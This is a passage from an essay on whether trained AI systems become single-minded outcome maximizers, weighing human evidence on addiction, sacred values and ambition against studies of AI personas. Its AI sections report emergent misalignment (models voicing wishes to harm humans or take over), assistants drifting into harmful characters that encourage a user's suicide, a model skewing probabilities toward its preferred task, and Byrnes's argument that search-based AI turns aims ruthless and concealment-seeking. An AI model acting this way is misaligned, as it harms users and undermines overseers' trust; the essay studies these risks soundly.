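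(σ + 2δ) × (how much the stock adds to the value of another dose) > (how steeply the harm from each addition to the stock rises)

So the same drug can hook an impatient person and leave a patient one alone.

Strong addictions also have a tipping point. Suppose a smoker's stock shrinks by 20 percent a year, and each year she smokes an amount equal to her stock minus 8. With a stock of 10, she smokes 2, which replaces what wears off. With a stock of 11, she smokes 3 while only 2.2 wears off, so her habit grows. With a stock of 9, she smokes 1 while 1.8 wears off, so her habit shrinks until she quits. A few months of stress could push her stock above 10 and leave her addicted even after the stress ends.

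The rational addiction model predicts that users will respond to price changes before they happen. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* found that earlier evidence for this was fragile. It then used a new test, based on cigarette taxes that American states had passed but not yet brought in, and found that consumption fell after the taxes were announced. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka, 1990) found that more addicted smokers responded more to prices in the long run than less addicted ones did.

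Smokers therefore seem to look ahead, but this doesn't show that their present and future behavior belong to one consistent plan, as in Becker and Murphy's model. A smoker who expected to break his own resolutions might also cut down before a tax rise. Addicts also join Alcoholics Anonymous, and it is hard to see why anyone carrying out the best available plan would need help to stop.

Even if the model were right, its addict would be maximizing over many ends rather than maximizing drug use. He weighs the drug against everything else he could buy and against his later health and earnings, although using it now means giving up more of these than it once did.

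### Wanting without liking

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, doubt that addicts are pursuing pleasure at all. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces "wanting" and that liking depends on something else. Researchers once thought that dopamine produced the pleasure of food and drugs. But rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas still licked their lips when an experimenter put sugar in their mouths, although they never went to get any.

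According to the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction, repeated drug use makes the dopamine systems of vulnerable people overreact to anything associated with the drug, sometimes for years. They come to want the drug more without liking it more. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel. They said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more.

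Addicts can be very flexible about means. They have to raise money, find a seller and negotiate a purchase, often in unfamiliar circumstances, and this takes more than a fixed habit. For an afternoon, then, an addict can behave much like an outcome maximizer. But the craving comes in bursts. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving in the middle of a long flight, and begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. A maximizer would have the same goal throughout the flight, even when it couldn't act on it.

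Many addicts also sincerely want to stop. Robinson and Berridge call their condition a motivational compulsion. An addict still chooses, unlike the man in Aristotle's example of compulsion, who is carried off by the wind and contributes nothing to what happens. The addict may resist many times, but the urge distorts his choice, much as starvation would. An addict who wants to stop has one end that often overrides his others and that he would gladly be rid of.

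### Fourteen dollars a day

Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, thinks that "compulsion" is the wrong word even in this weaker sense. He drew on a survey of more than 42,000 Americans, which asked those who had ever been dependent on a drug when it began and whether it had ended. About the same proportion of the remaining addicts quit each year, however long they had been addicted, so dependence had a half-life:

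share still dependent after t years = (1/2)^(t / half-life)

Half of the people addicted to cocaine had quit within 4 years, which means about 16 percent of those still addicted quit each year. The half-life was 6 years for marijuana addiction and 16 for alcohol addiction. Most people who became addicted to an illegal drug had stopped by about age 30, usually without professional help. They often said they wanted to be better parents or to stop embarrassing their families.

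Surveys can miss addicts who have died or won't respond, though Heyman argues that there are too few of them to change the conclusion. Robinson and Berridge reply more convincingly that many of those who quit easily may never have become strongly sensitized. But unless researchers measure sensitization first, this reply could be used to defend any theory of compulsion, however many people quit. Some studies do find that people whose brains react more strongly to drug cues are more likely to relapse.

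Heyman doesn't think addicts are rational either. In his account, a drug can be the best choice for the next hour each time an addict decides whether to take it, yet the worst choice for the year, and people quit when they begin to judge by the year. This plausibly describes someone who has several ends but keeps comparing them over too short a period.

Experiments with rewards support the view that other ends still matter to addicts. In contingency management, a clinic rewards patients for staying off drugs. *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes* describes an early scheme that gave cocaine users points worth $2.50 for their first clean urine sample and more for each later one, up to $16.50 by the end of the first month. They could exchange the points for merchandise.

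*Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* (Bolívar, Klemperer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 74 trials with 10,444 patients taking medication such as methadone. In the trials that rewarded abstinence from stimulants such as cocaine, the most a patient could earn averaged $14.51 a day. About 76 percent of patients offered rewards did better than the average patient who wasn't (a standardized effect of 0.70). Larger rewards worked better. Only seven studies followed patients after the rewards stopped, and in those the effect was close to zero (0.02).

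Someone who cared only about cocaine might accept money for a clean sample in order to buy more cocaine later, but would have little use for a toaster voucher. These patients evidently cared about other things too. This is evidence against the view that addicts have a single dominant end, but not against Becker and Murphy's model, in which addicts also respond to prices. The effect of the rewards didn't last, which suggests that they changed the patients' behavior but not their desires.

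### Compulsions and passions

A man with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash his hands for two hours a day. Washing dominates his life, but he is a poor example of a cleanliness maximizer. He repeats one ritual, whereas a maximizer would look for a better disinfectant, and he often knows that his hands are already clean. Most importantly, he typically experiences the urge as an intrusion and would be glad to be rid of it.

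The psychologist Robert Vallerand studies people whose lives center on an activity they love. He distinguishes harmonious passion, in which someone freely makes an activity part of her life and can set it aside, from obsessive passion, in which the activity controls her, often because her self-esteem depends on it. A runner with an obsessive passion might run on an injured ankle. Unlike the man at the sink, she thinks her activity is worthwhile, and she would be horrified if a doctor offered to cure her of caring about it. She may still wish that it controlled her less.

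The runner's passion is as strong as a maximizer's, but she wants to run today, herself, which is an odd goal for one. She would turn down a pill that gave her the same fitness without the running, and she has no interest in getting other people to run more miles. She resembles honest Nora, whose rule covered only what she herself said. If the runner wanted above all to hold a world record, she would be pursuing an outcome, and she might look into performance-enhancing drugs as well as shoes.

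### An offer that made things worse

Zealots endorse their ends wholeheartedly, so they may be better candidates. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All of them opposed the compromises involved, and some refused any such compromise, however great the benefit to their people. The researchers called those who refused, including 46 percent of the settlers, moral absolutists and said they held the issue as a sacred value.

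The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version had Israel give up 99 percent of the West Bank in return for a treaty creating two states. The second version added an American payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. Instead of money, the third added that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

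When the deal came with money, settlers who had only a strong preference against it opposed it less, while the absolutists became angrier and more supportive of violence. The same pattern appeared among Palestinian students and refugees, and also when the added benefit was a life free of the threat of violence. Concessions from the other side had the opposite effect. Among absolutist refugees, a symbolic concession by Israel roughly halved the odds of reporting joy at a suicide attack.

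An outcome maximizer would probably not react this way. A settler who cared only about how much land his people held could spend the money on land elsewhere or ignore it, so the payment should not make the deal worse in his eyes. He might fight the deal harder if he feared that the money would tempt his neighbors into accepting it. But a Palestinian concession should tempt them too, and concessions reduced opposition.

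A better explanation is that the absolutists had a rule against selling. In Thornley's test, an extra dollar merely fails to settle the choice, but here the sweetener made the offer worse because it turned a painful sacrifice into a sale. A utility function could include the insult, as it could include anything, but it would give no reason to expect a settler to gather resources to trade for land.

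Ginges and colleagues stress that sacred values need not have infinite worth, since people can weigh one against another. They also measured responses to hypothetical offers, and people might respond differently to a government offering real money.

### Fighters at Kudilah

For *The devoted actor's will to fight* (2017), Gómez, Atran and their colleagues interviewed 56 Kurds and Sunni Arabs who had fought the Islamic State (ISIS) at the village of Kudilah in northern Iraq. About ninety ISIS fighters had held out there against several hundred opponents, and more than half of the ninety had died. More than half of those interviewed had been wounded in battle.

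The researchers call someone a devoted actor if he holds a sacred value and feels that he and his group are one. On a tablet, each fighter had to drag a circle representing himself to either a circle for a group he belonged to or one for a value, such as an independent Kurdistan. Among the 56 fighters, 59 percent put at least one value above their own families. In a larger online study in Spain, more than 77 percent of participants chose the group, which for most of them was their family.

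The team then asked each fighter which of five things he would do for his values: die, let his family suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, or torture women and children. Those who had chosen a value over their families were willing to do more of these things. Fighters were also willing to do more the stronger in spirit they thought their side was compared with ISIS. Their willingness was not reliably related to how they compared the two sides' manpower and weapons. Gómez and Atran take this as evidence against the view that fighters calculate costs and benefits.

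The average fighter accepted about two of the five. Someone who wanted only an independent Kurdistan would object to torture only if he thought it would backfire. Some of these men may have reasoned that way, and others may have hidden what they would do. But the most likely explanation is that most of them had limits that their cause did not override, even on the front line.

The same person can refuse to trade and also pursue an outcome. A commander may refuse every offer for his homeland and still compare six ways of taking a village. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review of this research, allows that the competition for power between and within groups may involve a good deal of calculation. The two kinds of zeal have different consequences, because a man who will never sign away his village may be content to stay in it, while a man who wants the whole world under one law can use every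 additional army.

### Robert Moses

Extreme ambition comes closest to what Omohundro describes, because ambitious people collect power before they know what they will need it for. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) describes how Robert Moses shaped New York's parks, bridges and highways from the 1920s to the 1960s without winning an election.

Moses began as an idealist. In his twenties he designed a system for promoting the city's employees on merit, but politicians who relied on patronage destroyed it. Caro argues this taught him that good plans achieve nothing without power. He became an expert at drafting laws, and used them to give himself unusual powers to acquire land for parks on Long Island. Later he ran the Triborough Bridge Authority, which was supposed to close once its tolls had paid off its bonds. Moses drafted amendments that let it keep issuing bonds, so it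 kept collecting tolls that he could spend on more projects. At his peak he held twelve public posts at once.

Up to this point, Moses wanted power as a means, and he was very flexible about how he got it. Caro thinks Moses then came to want it for its own sake. In the 1950s, residents of East Tremont in the Bronx proposed moving one mile of an expressway slightly, which would have spared more than 1,500 apartments. Moses refused. Someone who wanted only to build good roads would have had little reason to reject a route that served just as well.

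Moses disputed Caro's portrait, and some later historians have judged him more kindly. The evidence about his motives is also ambiguous, because a man who always wants to build another bridge has good reason to keep his posts. To tell whether he wanted power for itself or in order to build, one would have to offer him control that was useless for building, like Lena's worthless choice between vouchers.

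If Caro is right, Moses departed from Omohundro's account. An ideal maximizer that seeks power in order to build parks continues to value power only as far as it produces parks. Moses seems to have come to value power for its own sake, at the expense of the parks. A person can thus become more single-minded while failing to protect his original goal.

### When one need crowds out the rest

Kruglanski, Szumowska and colleagues (2021), in *On the psychology of extremism*, offer one explanation for many of these cases. Most people have several basic needs, and each limits what they will do for the others. A climber wants to reach the summit, but she also wants to see her children again, so she turns back in a storm. When one need becomes dominant, it suppresses the rest, much like goal shielding on a much larger scale. Kruglanski and his co-authors call this motivational imbalance. If reaching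 the summit becomes dominant for the climber, she considers routes she would once have ruled out.

The theory covers admirable people as well as violent ones. The Association for Psychological Science's summary includes workaholism, extreme athleticism and "extreme humanism". *Extremism and the Extreme Personality* (Szumowska, Kruglanski and Kopetz, 2023) adds that some people are more prone to imbalance than others. According to *Violent Radicalism and the Psychology of Prepossession*, imbalance is usually brief across the animal kingdom. Violent extremists can sustain it for years because they believe a story that ties violence to personal significance, and their friends and relatives confirm it.

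Like an if–then profile, a theory this broad is informative only if a psychologist identifies the dominant need beforehand. It also groups a settler who refuses to sell with a conqueror who keeps going, although only the conqueror is trying to get as much of something as he can.

Still, the idea that needs restrain one another fits the evidence on addiction, where family and small rewards helped people stop. It also implies that moderation is a balance that can be upset. Robinson and Berridge describe patients with Parkinson's disease whose medication directly stimulates dopamine receptors. Up to 45 percent of them may develop strong new urges, and some begin to gamble or shop compulsively. The medication changed what these people pursued, even though their characters had been settled for decades.

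So human motives usually turn out balanced, but intelligence does not guarantee it. Even people whose motives are unbalanced don't look much like maximizers of one outcome. Some addicts quit for their children, the man at the sink wants to be free of his ritual, and most of the fighters had things they would not do. The human evidence for premise 3 therefore extends well beyond moderate people, though the ambitious are the most doubtful case.

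Doubtful cases matter out of proportion to their number, because people who want power above all are more likely to get it. Suppose one person in a thousand is like this, and such people are fifty times as likely as anyone else to reach high office. They would then hold about 5 percent of high offices. Moses kept his power for more than forty years, under a succession of mayors and governors, and never decided he had enough. He lost the last of it in 1968, when Governor Nelson Rockefeller merged the Triborough authority into a larger agency and left him without a real job there.

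## Do trained AI assistants have stable characters?

The argument from human character is relevant to AI only if AI systems have something like characters. Amodei thinks they do, and that these characters come mostly from human writing. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), sets out the hypothesis behind his view and the evidence for it. All three work at Anthropic, and they credit the idea to earlier writers.

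### An author and a character

Suppose a pretrained language model, before any further training, has to continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants himself. To do this well, the model needs some representation of what David wants and what he is likely to do about it. Pretraining covers so much text that the model learns to do this for a very large number of characters, including soldiers, swindlers, people on web forums and robots from science fiction.

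Developers can turn such a model into a crude assistant without further training. They write the start of a dialogue between a person and a helpful assistant, stop where the assistant would reply, and let the model continue. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. The model is still predicting text, but the most likely continuation is now a helpful answer.

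According to the persona selection model, post-training keeps this arrangement and refines one character in it. Marks and colleagues therefore distinguish the language model, which is like an author, from the assistant, which is like a character in the author's story. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the language model but sensible to attribute them to the assistant, as readers do with David.

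On this view, each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. If developers reward a certain answer, the model shifts toward the sort of character who would give that answer. Since characters who share one habit tend to share others, training on one narrow habit should change the assistant's behavior in many other situations.

### What insecure code did

An experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in 2025 produced a change of this kind. As Marks and colleagues describe it, training a model to answer simple programming requests with insecure code also led it to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It surprised them because the insecure code contained nothing about taking over the world.

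The persona selection model explains the result by what the code implies about its writer. Someone who adds security holes to a stranger's program without saying so is probably malicious, or at least not a competent and ethical assistant, so training on the code makes a malicious assistant more likely. If this is right, the same code should do less damage when it isn't a sign of malice. Researchers tested this by rewriting the requests so that the user openly asked for insecure code. The model trained on those examples did not become broadly misaligned. Anthropic used the same remedy when it told Claude that cheating in certain environments was welcome.

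In another experiment, unrelated to malice, a model was rewarded in training for using archaic names for birds. It then stated that the United States had 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The training had apparently led the assistant to answer as though it were the nineteenth century.

A model's internal activity also provides evidence. Researchers can break this activity into "features", each of which tends to become active when a particular concept comes up. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Marks and colleagues review, found a feature in GPT-4o that controlled much of its emergent misalignment. The model behaved worse when they strengthened the feature and better when they suppressed it. The feature was also active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary texts.

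These results suggest that an assistant's traits are more closely linked than a person's. In Hartshorne and May's tests, a child who copied in class was only a little more likely to steal, whereas the retrained model developed very different bad habits along with the first. Perhaps this is because the model learned about character from what people write, and people often write as though character were more unified than it is. Villains in novels, for example, are usually dishonest in small matters too. This explanation is a conjecture, but it would follow naturally from the persona selection model.

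Emergent misalignment also shows how quickly an assistant's character can change. People's traits usually take years to shift noticeably, and a month of writing bad code at work doesn't make a programmer want to dominate other people.

### Borrowed from people

Assistants also behave in human ways that no developer would have trained on purpose. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse when it did. Since panic didn't help it win, the panic is more likely to have come from human writing than from reinforcement learning.

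AI assistants pick up some of their behavior from writing about machines. Researchers at Anthropic forced Claude Opus 4 to begin its private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", the stock example in discussions of AI catastrophe. It is very hard to see how training could have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

Most of the features that researchers find in an assistant already existed before post-training. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1 percent were new. If researchers strengthen a feature that is active when a person in a text flatters somebody, the assistant will flatter its user. But features from pretraining may be easier to find and interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look better than it is.

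Assistants also make mistakes that almost no person would. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out privately that it was, answered that it wasn't, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the author's limited skill, just as a novelist who knows no chemistry might have a chemist say that water boils at 50°C. They may well be right, but if humanlike behavior supports the theory and all other behavior is attributed to the author's errors, the theory could fit anything, as the twitching robot's utility function did. The insecure code experiments are better evidence, because changing only the request changed the result as the theory requires.

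### Is the character all there is?

Even if the assistant character is harmless, something else in the system might be pursuing a goal. One view, popular among people who worry about AI, is that the language model is a "shoggoth", an alien monster from horror fiction, that wears the assistant as a mask for its own reasons. The opposite view is that the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own, so any goals the system has are the character's.

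Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in between, in which post-training creates a crude mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a version of Alice who lies. Or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, in which case users would get a misleading answer although neither character lied.

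A similar switch could keep users talking for as long as possible by trying one character after another, even if none of them cared about that. This matters when we apply premise 3, that people are not outcome maximizers, to machines, because the system as a whole could push toward an outcome while every character in it behaved like an ordinary person. Marks and colleagues expect such a switch to be simple and its "goal" to be fairly obvious from the training.

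The evidence is mixed. When a request for a poem about cats lacked the formatting that marks a conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. A pure text predictor would do the same, so this is some evidence against the model containing a hidden agent with constant goals.

In the other experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then set an easy probability problem if it landed heads or ask for a program for poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message broke off just before the result, and the model gave "heads" a probability of 88 percent and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variations, the model tended to favor whichever result led to the task the assistant preferred, whereas the version without post-training usually gave about even odds.

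Here the model was writing the user's words, so the assistant's preferences had affected more than its own lines. Honest Nora, who cares only about what she says herself, wouldn't load somebody else's coin. A model that does so behaves a little as if it preferred one state of the world to another. But training may simply have made everything the model writes a bit more like the assistant, without the model planning anything. Marks and colleagues think both explanations remain possible.

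### Drifting out of character

Post-training doesn't firmly fix the assistant's character. Anthropic reports a study in which researchers had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each play 275 characters, from editor to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The activity patterns differed most in how much the character resembled an assistant, with consultants and analysts at one end of the scale and hermits and ghosts at the other. The researchers call this scale the Assistant Axis. They found a very similar axis in some of the models before post-training, when the assistant end already included therapists and coaches.

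When the researchers pushed a model's activity away from the assistant's end of the axis, the model took on other identities more readily, and some models invented human names and careers for themselves.

Ordinary conversation can have a similar effect. In thousands of simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with code but drifted away from it when users confided emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama gradually became a distressed user's romantic companion and eventually encouraged the user's thoughts of suicide. In another, Qwen answered cautiously at first but later encouraged a user who believed he was awakening its consciousness.

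The researchers prevented much of this with "activation capping", which intervenes only when a model's activity moves outside the assistant's normal range, and then holds it at the edge of that range. Capping roughly halved the rate of harmful responses to prompts designed to draw out a harmful character, without reducing the models' scores on ability tests. It also prevented the harmful replies in the two conversations above.

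By Mischel's standard, the drift could be part of a stable character. The same kinds of conversation made all three models drift, so one could write an if–then profile for them, such as "if the user confides in the model, then it drifts." But this profile predicts when the assistant will stop behaving well. That resembles Doris's view that people's decency depends on circumstances that seem too small to matter. An assistant that is reliable only in conversations about code has at best a local trait.

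### Does a model do what it says it does?

An easy way to study an assistant's character is to give it a personality questionnaire. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) did this with 18 models and, for 12 of them, compared the answers with the model's behavior. Each model answered every item 27 times, under different instructions and settings. Post-training reduced the variability of the answers by 40 percent on the Big Five and 45 percent on self-regulation. It also made the models describe themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic.

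The behavioral tasks measured risk-taking, social bias, two aspects of honesty, and sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's opinion. Only about 24 percent of the links between a self-reported trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent ran in the direction that research on people would predict, and chance would give 50 percent. Larger models did somewhat better, with 64 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 percent for GPT-4o and 82 percent for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3 235B was reliably above chance.

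Mischel found that people's traits don't predict their behavior in one situation well either. Psychologists also usually ask whether people who call themselves honest behave more honestly than other people do, whereas Han and colleagues mostly asked whether a model behaves differently on the runs when it describes itself differently. That is like giving one woman the same questionnaire on 27 mornings. If her character never changed, her answers might still vary slightly with her mood, but those variations would predict nothing about her behavior, and she would seem to fail the test because she was so stable.

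Another of their experiments avoids this problem by changing the self-descriptions a great deal. Models told to be agreeable rated themselves as far more agreeable. A model whose rating was one standard deviation higher had about 50 times the odds of having received this instruction. For a sycophancy score one standard deviation higher, the odds were only about 1.03 times as high, so the instruction had hardly changed that behavior. The sycophancy task measured whether models gave way on moral dilemmas, and agreeable people don't necessarily do that. But telling models to show self-control also changed their self-descriptions without reliably changing how they gambled.

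Most of the same team then looked for conditions in which self-reports do predict behavior. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on four tasks. They measured the Big Five and also asked about specific intentions, such as whether the model meant to turn over cards carefully in a card game. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47. They ran each model about 54 times per task, with the questionnaire either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one.

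| Task | Self-report and behavior, same conversation | Self-report and behavior, separate conversations | Behavior in one set-up and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within the same conversation, the average correlation on the first three tasks was 0.40, about as high as in people. The Big Five predicted almost nothing on those tasks, with no correlation above 0.07. On implicit bias, the stronger a model's stated intention to sort names without prejudice, the more stereotyped its associations were.

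When models could not see the questionnaire, their self-reported sycophancy no longer correlated with their behavior, and a model's sycophancy in one set-up bore no resemblance to its sycophancy in the other. The questions had evidently pushed the model one way or the other, and it then acted on the answers it could see. Qwen3 235B had looked the most humanlike in the earlier study, but its correlation over all the tasks fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation between self-report and behavior across conversations: Claude Haiku 4.5, at 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B, at 0.66.

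Honesty held up better, but the task measured only whether a model's confidence stayed the same when it reviewed its own answers. A model could do well at this and still lie whenever lying was useful, so the result is weak evidence about whether any of these models resembles honest Nora.

### Too much like themselves

If assistants were like people as whole trait theory describes them, their behavior would vary with the situation but its average would be stable. For *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-OSS-120b and two agent programs built on GPT-4o-mini, collecting 39,240 records. In neutral conditions, the scores barely changed between trials.

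The researchers then told the models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar, or had been through one of six events, such as losing a job. When GPT-4o-mini was told it had been through a divorce, its extraversion fell by 10.3 points on a scale that runs to 60, and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14. The conscientiousness of AutoGen, one of the agent programs, fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places.

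Yu and colleagues conclude that models overreact compared with people. That comparison is shaky, partly because the averages they report for Claude after a divorce are tiny and hard to reconcile with the large changes they describe. Also, a chatbot has no spouse, so telling it that it is divorced amounts to asking it to answer as a divorced person would. A cheerful person given the same instruction might also choose gloomier answers without becoming any gloomier. The experiment shows that a model's self-description follows the role it is given, but it doesn't test how the model behaves.

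Once a model has a character, it may keep to it too steadily. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B six psychological profiles, such as "distressed and vulnerable" or "driven and assertive". Each model answered 127 questions under each profile and once without any, for a total of 2,667 responses. Having a profile changed the answers, but they differed little from one profile to another. On a measure of similarity in meaning where 1 is identical, a model's answers to the same question under different conditions averaged between 0.77 and 0.85.

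Harry and colleagues call the models "state-blind", meaning that they don't adapt to a user's changing state of mind. But the instructions told the model to *be* the person with the profile, so the experiment is better evidence about how models play characters than about how they respond to users. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. An anxious man and a confident one may both say you should return the extra change a cashier gives you, and any two answers to that question will have a lot in common.

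Harry and Feng (2026) measured the steadiness more directly in a follow-up, *Personas Are Not People*. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 simulate 1,667 Reddit users, each in three forums, and calculated how much of the variation in its Big Five behavior came from lasting differences between the simulated people. The share was 91 percent when the model was given only a fixed description of each person, and 80 percent when the instructions also mentioned the forum. Among the real users, it was about 1 percent.

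That last figure looks too low. It comes from an automated reading of three posts per person, and experience sampling puts the share at up to a third. But 80 or 91 percent is far too high by either measure. A simulated extravert is outgoing even at a funeral or in a library. When Harry and Feng gave the model a different identity for each situation, such as the one a person might adopt among friends, the average share fell to 29 percent. So the lack of variation between situations came largely from the fixed description, and it may not extend to an assistant that isn't simulating someone else.

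### How much character is that?

An assistant's character influences its behavior as well as how it describes itself. Strengthening or suppressing the relevant features changes what a model does, and training on insecure code changed far more than answers to a questionnaire. In some models, what the assistant said about its confidence also matched how it acted in a separate conversation. But an assistant's self-description is often steadier than its conduct, and models' reports of their own sycophancy are unreliable.

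Only characters that models play on request have good evidence of consistency in the simple sense of acting much the same everywhere. The default assistant seems less uniform. It keeps to its role in some kinds of conversation and departs from it in others.

To show that an assistant is consistent in the way people are, researchers would have to repeat Fleeson's work with models. They would sample the conduct of many different assistants across the same wide range of real conversations and measure how much of the variation came from lasting differences between the assistants. The studies here come closest by running single models repeatedly on a few tasks. The newest models named in the trait tests date from 2025, and Han and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering, so the figures may not hold for later models.

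A good result on such a test would be less reassuring than it sounds, because averaging hides variation between conversations. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even if two conversations with the same assistant correlated at only 0.05, averages over 1,000 conversations would correlate at 0.98. An assistant that loses its character once in 10,000 conversations would do so a thousand times in ten million, even if its average character were almost perfectly stable.

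## How does the training of an AI differ from the forming of a human character?

An AI assistant can sound like a person and still have acquired its character in a very different way. If something in human development keeps most people from being outcome maximizers, and AI training leaves it out, then human character is weak evidence about what trained systems will be like.

### From birth, and from random numbers

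Genes account for part of a person's character. Twin studies usually attribute roughly 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on the Big Five traits to genetic differences, while family and adoption studies give lower figures. But these heritability estimates measure only how people differ, so they leave out what almost everyone inherits, such as hunger, pain, fear and an interest in other people. If an inherited drive of this kind keeps people from being ruthless, the estimates would hardly reflect it.

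A language model starts as a huge set of random numbers, with no drives. Pretraining then gives it the speech and thought of millions of people, including what they say when they are hungry, although the model does not need food.

A body makes it hard to be single-minded. Ruth, the accountant who plays the cello, can't practise all day because she gets hungry, tired and lonely, and each need fades for a while once she has met it. Reinforcement learning usually combines everything the developer cares about into one score, and a higher score is always better. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single score hides conflicts between values and encourages the system to game it. They would keep a separate score for each value, but they leave open whether a developer can avoid eventually combining the scores.

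Children also depend on adults for years, and then live among people about as strong and clever as they are. A girl who cheats her friends has to face them again. A model in training typically attempts a task, gets a score and starts the next task with no memory of the last. Ghasemi and Crowley suggest letting systems learn good habits by watching better-behaved ones, then changing the rewards and the partners to see whether the habits last. No experiment has tested this proposal yet.

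The order of acting and reading differs too. A child acts from her first day and learns to read years later, whereas a model takes in an enormous amount of writing before it acts.

### Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes thinks human character comes mostly from one inherited drive, Approval Reward. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, he treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of such drives, including ones that make pain feel bad and food feel good when you're hungry. When you and Zoe are talking and paying attention to each other, Approval Reward makes you feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems upset. The feeling then spreads to similar situations, including those in which Zoe is absent and you only imagine what she would think.

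That last step matters most. Byrnes imagines secretly pressing a reward button whenever he notices his robot following the rules. He expects the robot to want to be seen following them and to be deceptive the rest of the time. In people, Approval Reward responds to thoughts and plans as well as events, so a person can be ashamed of a plan that nobody will ever discover.

Byrnes uses this to explain why people welcome changes in their own goals. Omohundro expects a maximizer to resist such changes, but people's wishes about their own desires come mostly from what their friends and idols would admire. If their friends admire people who grow and change their minds, they will want to change too. For the same reason, someone can want candy and wish she didn't.

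It also explains why people distrust unusual plans. When people take a highly paid job to give the money away, others often assume that they really want the money. Byrnes thinks this is because people so rarely begin a long plan unless the first step already makes them proud. The practice spread after a community formed that admired it.

He says society depends on this drive. He guesses that about 99 percent of people take pride in following norms, almost whatever the norms are, and will go to some trouble to punish those who break them, so there are enough honest judges and police officers to catch the corrupt ones.

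Private pride and shame are familiar to nearly everyone, but the rest of Byrnes's account is hypothesis. He attributes Approval Reward to small groups of cells in the hypothalamus, though he calls them hypothesized and says that nobody has worked out the details. He also has not shown that approval restrains people more than sympathy does, or more than the balance of needs that Kruglanski and his colleagues describe.

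How well the desire for approval restrains someone also depends on whose approval they imagine. One reader of the essay reported replacing the person whose approval he imagined with a fictional character. He said he then began to feel proud of selfish acts and was barely affected by the deaths of people he loved. This is a single anonymous anecdote, but Byrnes shares the general concern, and doubts that Approval Reward would work reliably in an AI even if someone managed to build it in.

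### Search and imitation

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people, will lack this restraint by default. Random actions never achieve anything impressive, he notes, so if an AI could found an innovative company and run it for years, something would have to explain how it found actions that worked. He thinks there are only two possible explanations in practice.

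One is search, in which the system has desires about the future and looks for actions that will fulfil them, as game-playing programs do. Byrnes says that this kind of search turns harmless-sounding aims into ruthless ones. For example, "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to make the human's happiness as probable as possible, perhaps by drugging them, and "It's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

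The other is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled person would do and does that. Most people aren't ruthless, so a system that copies them isn't either. Byrnes believes today's language models get nearly all their abilities this way and therefore show some of the effects of Approval Reward.

He then argues that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond what people already know, and developers will eventually replace them with systems that search. If developers instead change the models so that they can go further, the models themselves will rely on search. He expects ruthlessness in both cases unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

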